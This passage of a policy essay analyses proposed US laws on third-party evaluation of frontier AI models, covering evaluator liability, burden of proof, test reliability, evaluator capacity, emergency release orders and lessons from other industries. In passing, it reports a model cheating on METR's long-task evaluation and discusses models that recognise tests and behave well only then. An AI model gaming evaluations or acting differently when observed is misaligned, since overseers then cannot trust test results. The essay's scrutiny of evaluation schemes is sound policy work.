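The weak point is that the developer chooses its evaluator. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares this arrangement with UL, the American laboratory that manufacturers pay to test electrical goods. The article argues that UL's arrangement works because the person who buys a toaster is usually the person it would burn, so buyers insist on honest tests, whereas a frontier model can hurt people who never bought it. The article proposes involving insurers, who pay when a test misses something.

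FRONTIER takes nearly the opposite approach to liability. It protects licensed evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Instead, the government must revoke an evaluator's licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected. The evaluator keeps its licence if it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

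This gives an evaluator good reason to record its concerns. It may also encourage an evaluator to recommend every correction it can think of, much as doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary scans. A developer given 200 recommendations and 14 days would struggle to tell which ones mattered. The government could counter both distortions by assigning evaluators to developers and repeating a sample of their tests. These measures made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

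### The case for keeping tests voluntary

David Sacks, who called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", objects that compulsory tests could slow American developers and reduce their lead over China. He argues that the tests would also favor incumbents, because large companies can afford compliance departments that start-ups can't. A voluntary system can also adapt as methods change. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the large developers, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate". This wording lets developers skip tests that would provide no new information.

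These objections apply to some proposals much more than others. The July FRONTIER Act would delay a launch only if the secretary issued an emergency order. Its main testing duty would not cover companies below the $5 billion and $10 billion thresholds, so it would burden incumbents but not most start-ups. The objections apply more to MONITOR, because a queue for approvals would hurt a small company with one product more than a large one with ten.

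If smaller companies are exempt, a developer with modest revenue could build a very dangerous model and never need a licensed evaluator. However, the July bill's emergency orders can still reach any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that this count includes later modifications as well as the original training.

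Capture could also happen through the standards, since tests written by the large developers' staff might suit their products. But that can happen under voluntary testing too, where the developers choose the testers and often the terms. Sacks's argument supports keeping developers from drafting the rules more than it supports having no rules.

Industry has a more practical complaint, that external evaluations could expose secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic of an earlier House draft who objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements. A government or contractor that held the details of every frontier model would be an attractive target for spies. Each new evaluator adds to that risk, which is a reason to prefer a few well-protected bodies to a crowded market.

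### Who has to prove what

An objection from the other side is that most evaluation schemes put the burden of proof on the wrong party. If a model may launch unless an evaluator finds something terrible, the public has to prove danger, through testers who have a few weeks and limited access, against a company that has had the model for months. The July FRONTIER Act largely works this way, since the secretary must show in a hearing on an emergency order that adequate evidence supports it. Maloy, by contrast, thinks companies "ought to be able to show they’ve done their homework" before wide release.

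The amount of testing a model needs before launch depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. If a safeguard fails once in every 100 attempts, an evaluator who makes 300 attempts has about a 5% chance of seeing no failure, so 300 clean attempts are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing with equal confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean attempts. If the public bears the burden, the model launches after 300 attempts, but if the developer bears it, the model can't launch until the company has run millions of tests or found a better argument.

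The burden of proof is better placed on the developer, which knows the model best and profits from it. But a burden that no developer can meet amounts to a ban. Attackers don't choose their attempts at random, so even three million tests without a failure might miss the one trick that works. A fair rule would require the developer to prove something specific before it deploys a model above a set level of capability, such as that a safeguard meets a published standard or that monitors would catch a given kind of misuse.

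### Tests that aren't ready

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* states that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models reach the top scores on benchmarks, nobody reports the uncertainty in the results, and a certificate describes a system that may change the following week. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend.

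A legal threshold would make these problems worse. If a law had barred models that could complete 100-hour tasks, the release of GPT-5.6 Sol would have depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

Even a fairly accurate test can block more safe models than dangerous ones if failing it automatically stops a release. Suppose 10 models in 100 are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It flags eight dangerous models and nine safe ones. If every flagged model gets a second test with the same accuracy and independent errors, about six dangerous models and one safe one remain flagged. The retest makes a block much easier to justify, but it lets nearly two more dangerous models through. If a dangerous release would be catastrophic and a delay would last only weeks, blocking after one failed test might still be better.

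If a model can recognise tests, its good behaviour during one may mean little, but an attack is worrying whatever the model believed, as with Mythos 5. A law could therefore reasonably let a failed test trigger a duty, but it should not treat a passed test as proof of safety or as a defence in court.

Even while the science of evaluation is immature, developers can be required to give evaluators access, respond to their reports and submit fixes for retesting, because none of these steps requires an agreed benchmark. Some findings, such as an attack that visibly works, don't need a benchmark either. The immaturity of tests is therefore a serious objection to automatic vetoes, but only a weak one to duties of access and response.

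### Too few evaluators, and late ones

Six frontier models were released in three months in spring 2026. At that pace, a team that needs four weeks to evaluate each model would have 24 weeks of work every 13 weeks, and even two teams would have almost no slack. Biology, hacking and deception need different specialists, which multiplies the number of teams needed.

Under FRONTIER, developers must hire an evaluator starting a year after the government first licenses one with capacity to take the work. This keeps developers from being required to hire evaluators who aren't available, but an administration hostile to the law could keep the requirement from taking effect by licensing nobody. Applicants for a license must also show independence from the AI industry, which could exclude some of the few people who know how to do the tests. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*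 objects that the bill gives an under secretary a long list of tasks, including writing the licensing rules, but does little to establish the office that would carry them out.

SAFE AI would also take time to come into force. The secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would have to wait 18 months. In their comparison, Hashim and colleagues consider this delay SAFE AI's biggest flaw.

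When a release depends on an evaluation, the law has to specify whether the release can go ahead if the evaluator is late. American drug regulation allows this at one stage and not at another. A company may begin human trials of a new drug 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects, but it needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug. The FDA usually aims to decide within six or ten months of accepting a sales application, and if it misses that target, the drug stays off the market until it decides.

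If silence counts as approval, a developer can benefit by handing over documents slowly until the deadline passes, but if it counts as refusal, the agency can block a product by doing nothing. Congress could start the review period only when the evaluator has a working model and the records it requested, and pause it whenever the developer owes an answer. Silence could then count as approval for a modest update and as refusal for a model that has already crossed a dangerous threshold. The FDA draws a similar line between trials, which expose a limited number of patients under supervision, and sales, which expose the general public.

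### A power that officials could misuse

The government's conduct in June 2026 worried legislators of both parties. In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), five Democratic senators pressed the administration over unpredictable oversight and opaque standards. A bipartisan group asked the Commerce Department what legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria were behind its order to Anthropic, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. An official who can block a model can also use that power to punish a company for its politics or reward a competitor.

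This danger already exists under current law, because officials have stopped releases without a statute designed for the purpose. The July FRONTIER Act would impose some discipline by requiring the secretary to describe the danger, state what would end the order and notify Congress within three days. It would also make emergency orders the only lawful way for the government to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid that limit by citing another ground, such as espionage.

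The bill's protections are weakest at the start. A provisional order can last 45 days, and apart from constitutional claims, no court may review it until a final order follows. A company could therefore lose more than twice the 18 days that Anthropic's models were offline in June before it reaches a judge. The secretary must consult the under secretary but may overrule that official. The earlier House draft was safer. Attorneys general would ask a court for an injunction, an approach Fathom describes as "accountability without handing government a unilateral veto." Courts can act within days in an emergency, though judges would need technical help to do it well.

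The US Constitution limits the options further. Some courts have treated computer code as speech, and American courts are very suspicious of rules that require permission to speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to license films only if the censor decided quickly, carried the burden of proof and got a prompt ruling from a court. A developer could argue that publishing a model deserves the same protection. The government would answer that it is regulating what a machine can do, not a message. That argument would be stronger for a model that breaks into networks than for one that produces unpopular statements, and a statute confined to specific physical or cyber harms would be easier to defend.

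Congress also can't easily give binding power to a private body. In 1936, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, the Supreme Court rejected a law that let some coal producers set terms for the rest. In 2025, it upheld a telecommunications subsidy scheme that a private company helps to run, because the federal regulator keeps final authority. A law that obliged developers to obey METR would therefore be vulnerable to challenge, but it would be easier to defend if METR reported to an official who made the decision. Stationing government evaluators inside companies raises a separate question about searches without a warrant, though courts allow more inspection in industries with a long history of close regulation.

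### What other industries do with a finding

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make developers respond more consistently. Four American examples show how specific such mechanisms can be.

| Industry | Who must respond, and when | Who verifies the fix | What happens meanwhile |
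|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | The company has a year to answer the FDA's list of deficiencies or risk losing its application | The FDA, on resubmission | The company cannot sell the drug |
| Aviation | The operator must make an ordered repair by the date in the order, sometimes before the next flight | A certified mechanic records it, and the regulator can inspect | The aircraft may not fly once the deadline passes |
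| Nuclear power | The plant must explain a violation and its remedy in writing, usually within 30 days | Federal inspectors, including some stationed at the plant | The plant may keep running if the problem is minor |
| Financial audit | If the auditor formally reports a serious illegal act that managers have not remedied, the board has one business day to tell the regulator | The auditor, who must go to the regulator if the board doesn't | The company keeps trading, unless regulators intervene |

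In all four industries, a named party has to answer by a fixed date, and someone else can check the answer. AI evaluation in the United States mostly has neither. Whether the product stays in use depends on the industry and the danger, so a nuclear plant doesn't shut down over a paperwork error.

Financial audit is the closest match to FRONTIER, since a company hires and pays a private auditor that a public body supervises. Usefully, it also has a rule for when the evaluator is ignored. An auditor who finds a serious illegal act must take it past the managers to the board, and then past the board to the government. Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER Act both adopt a version of this rule in their 72-hour reports, but only for imminent catastrophes, so a serious flaw that posed no such threat would not trigger a report.

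AI differs from these industries in ways that make their pass marks harder to copy, but not their deadlines or independent checks of repairs. An aircraft stays the same between inspections unless somebody modifies it, and engineers know what stress will crack a wing. Drug regulators can ask for a trial with a clear result. Frontier models change every few months, and nobody has an agreed way to measure how likely one is to cause a disaster.

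The Federal Aviation Administration had long let Boeing employees certify parts of Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that this delegation, together with commercial pressure to avoid new pilot training, contributed to the failure of the 737 MAX. The plane's software could push its nose down based on a single sensor's readings. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

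Boeing faced competitive pressure because Airbus was selling a rival aircraft and airlines didn't want to pay for simulator training. Boeing expanded the software's power during development, and federal prosecutors later charged the company with deceiving the officials who decided how much training pilots needed. A government evaluator could have made the same mistake if Boeing had withheld the same facts. SAFE AI's government testers would therefore need to see design changes and internal test results as well as the finished model.

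Congress responded in 2020 by keeping delegation but tightening it. The regulator now approves the individual employees who certify on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with their work. An AI law could use the same approach for private evaluators if the government employed enough specialists to recognise a bad report. Without them, the official who could block a release would have to rely on an evaluator the developer had chosen.
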